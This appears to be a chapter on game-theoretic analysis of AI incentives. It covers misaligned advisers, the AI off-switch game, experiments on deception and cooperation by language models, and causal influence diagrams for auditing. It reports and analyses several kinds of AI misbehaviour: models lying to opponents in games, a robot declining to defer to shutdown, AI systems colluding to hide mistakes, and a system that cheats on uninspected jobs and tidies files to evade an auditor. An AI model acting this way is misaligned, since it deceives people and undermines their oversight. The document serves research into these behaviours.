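A receiver with its own data can reject reports that contradict that data. In Fudenberg and Liang's model of medical advice from the previous section, the AI's messages don't directly affect its payoff, as in cheap talk, but they must match the known share of patients who need treatment and the size of each patient group defined by the designer's chosen attribute.

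How much this check helps depends on how many patients need treatment. In the example where 40% need it, the attribute splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. A misaligned AI can claim that all the patients who need treatment are in the larger group. The designer would then treat that whole group, because the claim implies that 2/3 of its members (0.4/0.6) need treatment and the designer treats any group in which at least half do. In the worst case, everyone in that group is treated unnecessarily and the designer's payoff is −0.6, which is as much harm as an unrestricted lie could do.

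Now suppose 25% of patients need treatment and the groups contain 25% and 75% of patients. The designer treats a group only if at least half of it seems to need treatment. Even if the AI attributes all the need to the larger group, only a third of that group would seem to need treatment, so the designer won't treat it. The AI can still mislead the designer about the smaller group. The worst case is −0.25, when nobody in that group needs treatment, and the best is 0.25, when everybody does. In general, if an attribute could identify exactly the patients in need, a misaligned AI can use it to get everyone else treated only if at least a third of patients need treatment.

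When fewer than a third need treatment, choosing an attribute that separates a smaller group reduces the possible benefit and the risk at the same rate. With these payoffs, a designer who gives the best case more than half the weight should let the AI influence as many of these decisions as is useful, and a designer who gives it less than half should let the AI influence none.

The designer in this model acts on any report that passes the check as if it were true. A receiver in a Bayesian signaling equilibrium would still discount such a report for the chance that a misaligned AI sent it. Fudenberg and Liang's worst case also assumes that the misaligned AI wants to harm the designer, not just pursue some other goal, so it gives a bound on the damage rather than a prediction of what a misaligned system would do.

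### The human as sender

The AI system can also be the receiver. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a robot that wants to maximize a human's payoff but doesn't know the human's preferences. The human sends a set of choices between options, and the robot estimates the preferences from those choices. The robot can then carry out a proposed action, do nothing, or defer to the human, who either allows the action or switches the robot off.

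For example, suppose the robot thinks its proposal is worth 3 to the human with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the human never makes a mistake, deferring is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, because the human stops the proposal if it is harmful. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 1.8 − 3e, so the robot should defer only if e is below 40%. A robot that is certain the proposal is worth 3 loses 3e by deferring, so it won't defer to a human who makes any mistakes.

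Benavoli and colleagues prove that, for a robot that learns from the human's choices, deferring is always optimal if the robot is uncertain and the human is rational, and never optimal if the robot is certain and the human is prone to random errors. Even a small penalty for communicating makes a robot that is certain stop deferring to a rational human. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred, while robots that represented their uncertainty sometimes did.

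In most versions of this game, the human has no reason to lie, because the robot shares the human's goals. An exception is when the human expects to make a particular mistake later and could prevent it by misleading the robot now. Because the model assumes shared goals, these results show how a well-intentioned robot could resist shutdown, but not how to control a robot with other goals.

### Experiments with language models as senders

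*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) tested eight language models as the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each prompt stated ω, b and the payoff rule, and asked for one message. The main experiment used five values of b and 200 values of ω. Its prompts were neutral, stressed honesty or told the model to maximize its own payoff. The models gave 39,569 responses across this experiment and later variants. The table shows how much the messages revealed about ω, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation.

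| Adviser's bias b | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Most ranges possible in equilibrium** | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Information in that equilibrium** | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| **Information in the models' messages** | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

On average, the models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows (excluding Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its responses). They usually reported ω + b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that number. Telling the models to be honest or to maximize their payoffs made almost no difference. A report of ω + b is false if the user takes it literally, but a user who knows b can subtract it and recover ω exactly. Whether the report deceives the user therefore depends on how the user interprets it, which is why some researchers define deception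 by its causal effects.

This doesn't show that the models would stay informative if vagueness gave them a higher payoff. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used a statistical receiver that learned from the messages to subtract the exaggeration. Against that receiver, the adviser's loss from full revelation is only b², or 0.014 at b = 0.12, compared with 0.050 in the equilibrium with two ranges, so an honest adviser and a payoff-maximizing one could both have revealed ω.

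Another variant tested whether the models could produce the equilibrium. When the prompt gave the correct number of ranges, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20–64%, and the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. When the prompt gave an impossible number, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a range from the true equilibrium in 9–35% of its messages, and no other model did so in more than 2%. The other models may have been applying a familiar formula to whatever number they received. The original software misread many of these answers, for example by treating "Interval 7" as the number 7, so these percentages come from checking the stated ranges directly.

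In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) looked for lies that could benefit the model. They tested eight models current in 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each model chose one of two actions and then wrote a free-form message to another player, who had not yet chosen. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it named the action the model had not taken. They ran 144 trials per model in each condition.

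In matching pennies, where one player wins exactly when the other loses, the models deceived in 217 of 1,152 trials, or 19%. The rate was 6% when all payoffs were zero, and 4% in matching pennies when the other player had already chosen and a lie could no longer help. Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" reduced the rate in matching pennies to 9%. With that reminder, GPT-4 Turbo went from 23 deceptive trials to none, but Llama 3 70B only went from 71 to 58. The models also deceived in 15% of trials in the stag hunt, a game where both players do best by cooperating. In nearly all of those cases, the model announced the cooperative action and took the safe one.

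The models lied more when lying could help, but most of them lied less than they would in equilibrium. The players' interests in matching pennies are completely opposed, so the only equilibrium outcome is babbling, where messages are unrelated to actions. A babbling player who named an action every time would name the wrong one about half the time. Llama 3 70B's rate of 49% is close to this. The other seven models ranged from 0% to 28%, so if most of their remaining messages truthfully named an action, an opponent could have won more than half of the games by believing them.

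## Multiple equilibria and how one is selected

A game can have several equilibria that survive every refinement described so far. The standard example is the *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Two AI agents face the same choice if a joint project succeeds only when both work on it and each could instead finish a smaller task alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
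|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to stag would get 0 instead of 3. Since switching is strictly worse in each case, neither trembling-hand perfection nor the restrictions on beliefs in signaling games rule out either equilibrium. The analyst therefore has to select an equilibrium before determining whether an agent has an incentive to cooperate, because hunting stag yields 1 more than hunting hare in the stag equilibrium and 3 less in the hare equilibrium.

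If a player thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so stag is better only if p is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4 the player is indifferent, which gives a third equilibrium where both players hunt stag with probability 3/4 and each gets 3 on average.

Even if a player cares about its partner's payoff, its best choice still depends on what it expects the partner to do. For a player that maximizes the sum of the two payoffs, stag is worth 8p + 3(1 − p) and hare is worth 3p + 6(1 − p), so the threshold for choosing stag falls to 3/8. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same player would cooperate whatever it expected.

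### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player gets more in it, as both players do when they hunt stag. Hunting hare is *risk-dominant*, which in a symmetric game with two actions means that it is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, hunting hare has an expected payoff of 3 and hunting stag has an expected payoff of 2. In other two-player games with two such equilibria, the analyst multiplies the players' losses from deviating alone from each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, the product is 1 × 1 = 1 for the stag equilibrium and 3 × 3 = 9 for the hare equilibrium. If catching a stag were worth more than 6 to each player, the threshold would fall below 1/2 and the stag equilibrium would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

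In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten built a general theory of selection on these two ideas. It assumes that rational players will all reason to the same equilibrium. Payoff dominance takes priority, so the theory selects stag. Risk dominance decides when no equilibrium is better for everyone. The theory must also treat players in identical positions alike, so it selects the inefficient mixed equilibrium in the earlier game where two agents prefer different communication protocols.

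In 1990, Aumann questioned the priority of payoff dominance. Suppose a hare is worth 3 to a player who hunts it alone but only 2 if both hunt hare. Each player then wants its partner to hunt stag, whichever animal it plans to hunt itself. It would promise to hunt stag in either case, so the promise gives the partner no information. With the payoffs in the table, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever its partner does, so it has no such reason to lie. Harsanyi later proposed a theory based on risk dominance alone.

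### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often coordinate by using details that a payoff table leaves out. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Any other place would have worked as well if both had gone there, but Grand Central stood out. Schelling called solutions that stand out in this way *focal points*. They work only if the players notice the same feature and expect each other to act on it.

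AI models may share focal points because they learned from similar text, but those focal points may be features that a person would ignore. Cobben and colleagues gave models coordination scenarios with two options and stated the payoffs. Two copies of a model matched 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, the rate fell by 10.5 percentage points on average, so some of the coordination came from picking whichever option was listed first. The rate fell by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

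### Global games

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that a little private uncertainty about payoffs can leave only one equilibrium. Suppose a hare is worth x instead of 3, where x could lie anywhere in a wide range. Each player sees its own estimate of x, with an independent error drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1.

A player whose estimate is above 4 hunts hare whatever its partner does, because a stag is worth only 4. A player whose estimate is 3.9 knows that the estimate is off by at most 0.1, and would hunt stag if it were sure its partner would too. But the partner's estimate is above 4 with probability 1/8, so stag is worth at most 7/8 × 4 = 3.5, and the player hunts hare. By the same calculation, a player hunts hare at every estimate above about 3.85. A player with an estimate of 3.8 must then allow for a partner whose estimate is above 3.85, so it hunts hare too, and the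 same reasoning extends to lower estimates.

The process stops at 2. Suppose everyone with an estimate above some boundary k hunts hare. A player whose estimate is exactly k thinks its partner's estimate is equally likely to be above or below k, so stag is worth at most 2, and hare is better as long as k is above 2. The same reasoning works upward from estimates below 0, where stag is always better. Players therefore hunt stag when their estimates are below 2 and hare when they are above 2. If x is 3, they hunt hare, although both know they would do better by hunting stag together.

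As the errors shrink toward zero, this argument selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in games with two players and two actions. It assumes that neither action is best over the whole range of possible payoffs and that the players' errors are private. If both players see the same estimate, each knows what the other saw, and both equilibria are possible again. Two copies of an AI model that read the same document may be close to that case.

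### Evolution and learning

Players may also reach an equilibrium by adjusting to past play, without reasoning about each other's beliefs. If everyone in a large population best responds to what the population did in the last round, the outcome depends on the starting point. Everyone ends up hunting stag if more than three quarters of the population hunt stag at the start, and hare if fewer do.

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob added occasional mistakes to such a process in 1993. In a population of 100, about 25 simultaneous mistakes are enough to move everyone from stag to hare, while the reverse takes about 75. As mistakes become rarer, a move from hare to stag becomes far less likely than a move from stag to hare, so in the long run the population spends almost all its time at hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium. But the long run can be too distant to matter. If each player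 errs 1% of the time, the probability of 25 or more mistakes in the same round is about 10⁻²⁷, so a population that starts with stag will in practice stay there.

Which equilibrium is selected also depends on the players' attitude to risk. Payoffs already include this attitude, but the rewards given to a learning system may not. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds that when the equilibrium with the highest rewards differs from the safe one, changing the learners' attitude to risk can move a large population from one to the other. When a single equilibrium is both better and safer, it is selected whatever their attitude to risk.

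Imitation can produce yet another outcome, because it rewards whoever does better than others nearby. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) simulated this process with language models in a game where a group must raise enough contributions to avoid a possible collective loss. When the population was a single group, selection favored Qwen3-235B, which contributed least, and groups reached the target less often than if the models had been chosen at random. In larger populations with a moderate or high risk of loss, selection favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose copies achieved the best possible total when they played together. The favored models changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed a candidate model.

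None of these theories describes how language models form expectations, so *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of language models in stag hunts, treats the theories only as reference points.

### Repeated games and the folk theorem

Repeating a game can add equilibria. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma about autonomous weapons, a state gets 2 if both limit, 1 if both accelerate, 3 if it alone accelerates and 0 if only its rival does. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and both states limit until one accelerates, then both accelerate from then on. A state that keeps limiting averages 2 per round. One that accelerates gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a weighted average of 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ. Limiting is therefore an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2.

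The *folk theorem* generalizes this example. A Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game can produce any combination of average payoffs that the players could achieve together, provided that they are patient enough and each gets more than the others could hold it down to. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that, under mild conditions, the same is true of subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the threats behind these outcomes can be credible.

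In the weapons game, a state can always get at least 1 by accelerating. One equilibrium therefore has state A always limiting while state B accelerates every third round, so A averages 4/3 and B averages 7/3. If either departs from this pattern, both accelerate forever. It is also an equilibrium for both states to accelerate in every round.

A proof that cooperation is an equilibrium among patient players is a weak finding, because almost any other outcome can also be an equilibrium. The folk theorem also covers cooperation that an overseer would not want, such as a tacit agreement between AI systems to hide each other's mistakes. It requires players to observe and remember enough of the past to punish deviations. If there is a known final round, both states would accelerate in it, and backward induction then leaves acceleration in every round as the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

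### Claims about every equilibrium and claims about some

In the stag hunt, the players cooperate in some equilibrium but not in every one. The best equilibrium gives each player 4 and the worst gives each 3. Computer scientists often report the *price of anarchy*, which is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, here 8/6. The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead, and is 1 here. A safety guarantee must normally hold in the worst equilibrium, unless someone can steer the players to a better one.

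Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee of this kind in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. In their setting, several AI providers with different goals each commit to a policy for how their model will converse. A user who knows these policies talks to the models and then acts. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs equals the user's payoff, apart from a constant and an error of at most ε. For example, a doctor may consult models made by rival drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also wants to sell its own drugs. Because a sale for one company is a lost sale for a rival, these biases can cancel in the average.

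Suppose there are two companies and the doctor's payoff is the average of theirs. The doctor currently gets 0.6 and would get 0.9 with full information from either company. If one company provided that information, the doctor would gain 0.3, so the companies' payoffs would rise by 0.6 in total and at least one company would gain. The doctor would act the same way whichever company provided the information, so a company that would gain could provide it itself. The current situation is therefore not an equilibrium.

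With an error of ε, the same reasoning shows that in every Nash equilibrium among the providers, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model. This holds if such a model could lead the user to the best action, or if the user evaluates all the models and then relies on only one.

A claim about *some* equilibrium requires much weaker assumptions than a claim about every equilibrium. If two providers both reveal everything they know, neither can change what the user learns by changing only its own strategy. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium however misaligned the providers are, so the existence of this equilibrium is not evidence that competition will lead to full disclosure.

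A follow-up by Collina, Goel and colleagues, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), considers several users with different preferences. If providers can use a different policy for each user, a similar guarantee holds in every equilibrium. If each provider must use one policy for everybody, some equilibria can be almost worthless to the users.

The proof uses an example like this one. Two providers know a number from 1 to 20. Each of two users gets 1 for naming it, 0.1 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Provider 1 gets 0.25 if user 1 names the number and 0.75 if user 2 declines. Provider 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped.

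| | Both providers reveal nothing | Both providers reveal the number |
|---|---|---|
| **Each user's payoff** | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Each provider's payoff** | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Both columns are equilibria. When neither provider reveals the number, a guess is worth only 0.05, so both users decline. If one provider revealed it, both users would learn the number and that provider's payoff would fall to 0.25. When both providers reveal it and one stops, its users switch to the other provider and the outcome stays the same. Payoff dominance among the providers selects the equilibrium in which neither reveals the number, which is worse for the users. With personalized policies, provider 1 could tell only user 1 and get 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so silence would no longer be an equilibrium.

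Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets with up to six providers, in which the user relied on a single provider. They computed the equilibrium that was worst for the user and the one that providers reached by taking turns making profitable changes. In the worst equilibrium, the user sometimes got exactly the guaranteed minimum but usually got more. In about a quarter of the markets based on movie ratings, the providers reached an equilibrium that was better for the user than the worst one.

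Even a guarantee that holds at every equilibrium doesn't apply if the providers never reach one. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) cites proofs that, when several senders try to persuade a receiver, computing one sender's best response is NP-hard and finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard in general.

### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tests how groups of language models settle on one of many equally good equilibria. In each main experiment, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs and each chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention a larger group. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed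 on a single name by round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

The payoffs don't favor any name, but some names won much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference in their first choice. With two names, M and Q, agents almost always kept a name that had just succeeded and switched after a failure. A bias appeared by the third interaction. After failing with M and then Q, an agent chose M 85% of the time. After failing with Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing a single agent without any history would have missed this bias.

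Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other name. Once the number of these agents passed a critical threshold, the whole population switched to their name. The threshold was higher when the name being replaced was a favored one. An operator who controls enough agents could therefore move a population to a different equilibrium without changing anyone's payoffs.

Agents can fail to agree if each sees everyone's opinion at once. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes experiments by De Marzo, Castellano and García in which a model adopts one of two opinions with probability ½[tanh(βm) + 1]. Here m is that opinion's lead over the other, as a share of the group, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The expected lead after everyone updates is tanh(βm), or roughly βm when m is small, so a small lead grows only if β is above 1. In some models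 β falls as the group gets larger, and beyond a critical size the group no longer reaches consensus.

### Cooperation among language models

Besides prisoner's dilemmas, Cobben and colleagues tested their models on 317 stag hunts. Two copies of the same model each read the scenario as a story without explicit payoffs and advised one side. Each game lasted one round, with no communication.

| Share of cooperative choices | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
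|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 85% | 18% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 85% | 27% |
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 70% | 98% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 31% | 59% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 20% | 2% |
| **Average of all 15 models** | 57% | 47% |

The results for Gemini 3 Flash fit a player that maximizes its own payoff and expects its partner to cooperate. Those for Claude 4.5 Opus fit a player that cares about the total payoff but isn't always confident enough in its partner to hunt stag. Other explanations are possible, because the experiment did not measure the models' beliefs. With the payoffs used at the start of this section, a player does best by hunting stag if its partner hunts stag 85% of the time, but by hunting hare if its partner hunts stag only 70% of the time.

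Playing against copies also makes coordination look easier than it may be in practice. When different models played each other, they made the socially best choice 6 percentage points less often on average across all the games. Presentation also affected the models' choices. When the researchers removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and gave only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time.

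Six of the models also played with added institutions. A trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of socially best choices from 62% to 93%. Messages and contracts sometimes led to worse outcomes. In Chicken, a game where each side wants the other to give way and a crash is the worst outcome, models often went straight after learning that the other side would swerve. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts.

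In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models in 38 games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. In coordination games, the models matched their partners' choices in 62% to 85% of rounds. In a stag hunt, this measure counts a round as a success whether both players choose stag or both choose hare, so it doesn't show which equilibrium they reached.

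Cooperation rates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Sixteen mostly smaller models played both each other and fixed strategies, with five trials for each pairing in each game. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial each. Their results therefore show how they respond to particular opponents, not which equilibrium they would reach together.

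The prompts announced the final round, so backward induction predicts no cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last, when the opponent could no longer respond. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round nine, but never in round ten. That resembles the best response to tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. In the standard game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 5, so cooperating until the last round and then defecting scores 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout.

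Cooperation rates also changed between versions of similar models. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash series, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Upgrading one agent can therefore change the best response of every agent that interacts with it, even if the payoffs stay the same.

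## Incentive claims that depend on other agents' strategies

Much of the research on AI incentives considers one system in a fixed environment. In that setting, an analyst can often read the system's incentives from a causal diagram, sometimes without knowing any payoffs. This no longer works when the environment includes another agent whose strategy depends on what it expects the system to do.

### Incentives of a single agent

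A *causal influence diagram* is a single-agent influence diagram whose arrows represent causal effects, so it can be used to predict what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside.

The *value of information* of a variable is how much the agent's best achievable expected payoff rises if it can see the variable before deciding. Suppose the auditor in the audit game inspects a random 20% of jobs and never changes this rate. With a penalty of 4, a system that can't predict the inspections has an expected payoff of at most 0. If it could see the inspection schedule, it would comply on the jobs due for inspection and cheat on the other 80%, for an expected payoff of 0.8. The value of seeing the schedule is therefore 0.8.

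In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues added two related concepts. One is the *response incentive*, which an agent has for a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable from outside would change the agent's decision in at least some circumstances. A system that sees the schedule has a response incentive for it. If the auditor's budget affects the schedule, the system also has one for the budget, even though learning the budget would not help it once it has seen the schedule. Response incentives matter for fairness because a hiring algorithm that has one for applicants' race would, under every optimal policy, treat some applicants differently if their race were different.

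An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* for a variable if it can gain by influencing that variable. To test for one, the analyst keeps the agent's decision the same but gives the variable the value it would have had after a different decision. The incentive exists if, for some alternative decision, this changes the expected payoff under every optimal policy. For example, suppose the auditor always inspects 10% of tidy files and 50% of untidy ones. The system's best option is to cheat and tidy the file, which has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. If the auditor inspected that tidy file as often as an untidy one, the same decision would give −1.5. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive for the inspection, but not for the file's disk space if that affects neither the inspection nor the payoffs.

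Such an incentive requires a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the agent's payoff. If the diagram has no such path, an analyst can rule out the incentive without knowing the probabilities or payoffs.

### When another agent adapts

The inspection rates for tidy and untidy files were fixed in that example. If the auditor chooses them, they are part of its strategy. If it learns that cheating systems tidy their files, it has a reason to inspect tidy files more often, and the advantage of tidying may disappear. The path of arrows is still there, but the effect along it depends on how the auditor responds to a tidy file.

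The value of seeing the schedule also changes if the auditor knows about the leak. The auditor then expects the system to cheat on every uninspected job. It would lose 4 by leaving a job uninspected and loses 1 by inspecting it, so it inspects every job. The system always complies and gets 0, the same as without the leak.

| | No leak | Leak, auditor unaware | Leak, auditor aware |
|---|---|---|---|
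| **Jobs with cheating** | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| **System's expected payoff** | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Auditor's expected payoff** | −1 | −3.4 | −1 |

The cheating stops if the auditor knows about the leak, but an analyst who treated the auditor as a fixed part of the environment would conclude that the leak encourages cheating. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to model the other agent's choice as a decision. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) makes this change in an example about deterrence, where the choice to launch an aggressive operation becomes a second agent's decision.

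A single agent's value of information is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Hammond and colleagues point out that it can be negative when other agents know about the information.

### Mechanized diagrams

An ordinary influence diagram shows what each agent knows when it acts, but not how it chooses its strategy. Hammond and colleagues add this information in a *mechanized* diagram, which gives every variable an extra parent, its *mechanism*, that determines how the variable depends on its other parents. A chance event's mechanism is a set of probabilities, and a payoff's mechanism is a payoff table. A decision's mechanism is the agent's *decision rule*, the part of its strategy that covers that decision. Arrows from other mechanisms into a decision rule show what the agent takes into account when choosing the rule.

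In the hiring game, the firm's rule depends on the share of hard-working workers, the firm's payoffs and the worker's rule. The worker's rule depends on the worker's payoffs and the firm's rule. Neither rule has an arrow from the other player's payoffs, because a player who knows the other's rule can work out a best response without knowing the reasons for that rule.

The solution concept also determines whether there is an arrow from the share of hard-working workers to the worker's rule. Workers know their own temperament, so the share doesn't affect what is best for either type. But if there were no lazy workers, Nash equilibrium would allow any plan for them, because the plan would never affect anyone's payoff. The arrow is therefore present under Nash equilibrium but absent under a concept that requires good decisions in every situation.

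Each player's rule depends on the other's, so the arrows form a loop, which standard causal diagrams don't allow. A loop can have one solution, several or none. To solve it, the analyst specifies which rules each agent might choose in response to all the other mechanisms. If agents choose best responses and each makes only one decision, the solutions are the Nash equilibria. Other specifications give subgame-perfect equilibrium, trembling-hand perfect equilibrium or an approximate equilibrium. The solution concept is therefore an explicit part of the causal model.

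The loop also explains how a change to one agent's payoffs can change another agent's rule. In the audit game, the penalty is part of the system's payoffs, which have an arrow to the system's rule but not to the auditor's. Yet in equilibrium, a larger penalty changes only the auditor's rule. Arrows show only direct dependence, so the analyst has to solve the whole loop to find out which rules change.

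### Interventions that agents anticipate

The effect of changing a game from outside depends on whether the players know about the change when they choose their strategies. For an *unanticipated* intervention, the analyst solves the original game and then makes the change, keeping the strategies fixed. For an *anticipated* intervention, the analyst makes the change first and then solves the new game. Hammond and colleagues call the first kind post-policy and the second pre-policy, and stress that they differ in what the players know, not in the order of play.

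Their framework assumes that either every agent knows about an intervention or none does. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) lets each agent see any subset of the interventions. The table shows why this matters when the penalty in the audit game rises from 4 to 9.

| Who knows about the larger penalty | Jobs with cheating | Jobs inspected | Undetected cheating |
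|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| **Only the system** | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| **Both players** | 25% | 10% | 22.5% |

If only the system knows about the penalty, the auditor keeps inspecting 20% of jobs, so the system's expected payoff from cheating is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and it complies. Tsebelis's conclusion that penalties don't affect crime applies only to the last row. A developer could deter cheating by telling the system about the penalty without telling the auditor, but only until the auditor noticed that its inspections never found anything.

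### Questions about the hiring game

The hiring game has three kinds of equilibrium when half of the workers are hard-working: nobody goes to university, hard-working workers go half the time, or everyone goes. Hammond and colleagues use this game to show that a causal question can have a set of answers.

Suppose we observe that a worker went to university and want to know the worker's expected payoff. The observation rules out the equilibrium in which nobody goes. If only hard-working workers go, the worker is certain to get a job and has a payoff of 5 − 1 = 4. If everyone goes, the payoff is 4 for a hard-working worker and 3 for a lazy one, or 7/2 on average. The answer is 4 or 7/2, depending on the equilibrium. If we instead learn that the worker's *strategy* is to go regardless of temperament, only the equilibrium in which everyone goes fits, and the answer is 7/2.

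Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university and the firm doesn't know this. Forced attendance doesn't depend on temperament, so the average cost is 3/2. If the firm hires graduates with probability a, the worker's expected payoff is 5a − 3/2. In the two equilibria where some workers choose to go, a is 1 and the payoff is 7/2. In the equilibrium where nobody goes, the firm's plan for graduates never affects anyone, so a can be anything from 0 to 1 and the payoff can be anything from −3/2 to 7/2.

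Hammond and colleagues list only the two end values, which correspond to a firm that rejects all graduates and one that hires them all. But in another equilibrium, for example, the firm would hire graduates with probability 1/2, which gives the worker a payoff of 1. Sequential equilibrium doesn't narrow this range, because the firm may believe that an unexpected graduate is hard-working with probability 1/3, which makes it indifferent between hiring and rejecting. The intuitive criterion and D1 don't narrow it either. When an intervention puts players in a situation that never arises in equilibrium, the result depends on how they planned to act there.

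An announced intervention can remove this uncertainty. Suppose a public lottery sends half of all workers to university, regardless of temperament. The firm knows that a degree now reveals nothing about temperament, so it thinks every worker is hard-working with probability 1/2. This is above the threshold of 1/3, so it hires everyone. Workers get 5, and university lowers the payoff of the half who attend by an average of 3/2, so the expected payoff is 17/4. The next table compares this with a secret lottery and with forcing everyone to attend.

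| Worker's expected payoff | Firm doesn't know | Firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone has to go** | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **A lottery sends half** | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

Questions about blame are harder because they often depend on what would have happened if an agent had followed a different strategy. Other agents might then have changed their strategies too, and perhaps reached a different equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues describe two ways to decide which strategies carry over to the imagined situation. The simpler way is to re-solve the game from scratch, but this can discard relevant evidence about how the agents actually behaved. The other is to keep every decision rule that the change could not have affected and recompute only the rest. If agents randomize, either method also requires an assumption about whether their random choices would have come out the same way.

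### Information that makes a player worse off

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that can advise a defender in a conflict with an attacker. In the simplest example, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one of them. A player who finds the treasure alone gets 1, and the players split it if both find it. Without advice, each gets 1/2 on average. Telling only the defender where the treasure is raises the defender's expected payoff to 3/4, but telling both players leaves it at 1/2.

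Good advice can also make the defender worse off, even if the attacker never hears it. In another game, the state is A or B with equal probability. The defender guesses the state or declines to guess, and the attacker chooses L or R. The defender's payoff comes first.

| | Defender guesses right | Defender declines | Defender guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker chooses L** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | −10, 0 |
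| **Attacker chooses R** | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | −10, 0 |

Without advice, a guess is right half the time, so guessing gives the defender an average of −4 against L and −3 against R. Declining is better in both cases, so the attacker expects the defender to decline and chooses R. The defender then gets 3.

Suppose the game also includes an AI that observes the state, can tell the defender privately, and has the objective of maximizing the defender's payoff. Whatever the attacker does, a correct guess gives the defender 1 more than declining, so the AI always reveals the state and the defender always guesses correctly. The attacker knows about the AI and expects this, so it chooses L, and the defender gets 2 instead of 3.

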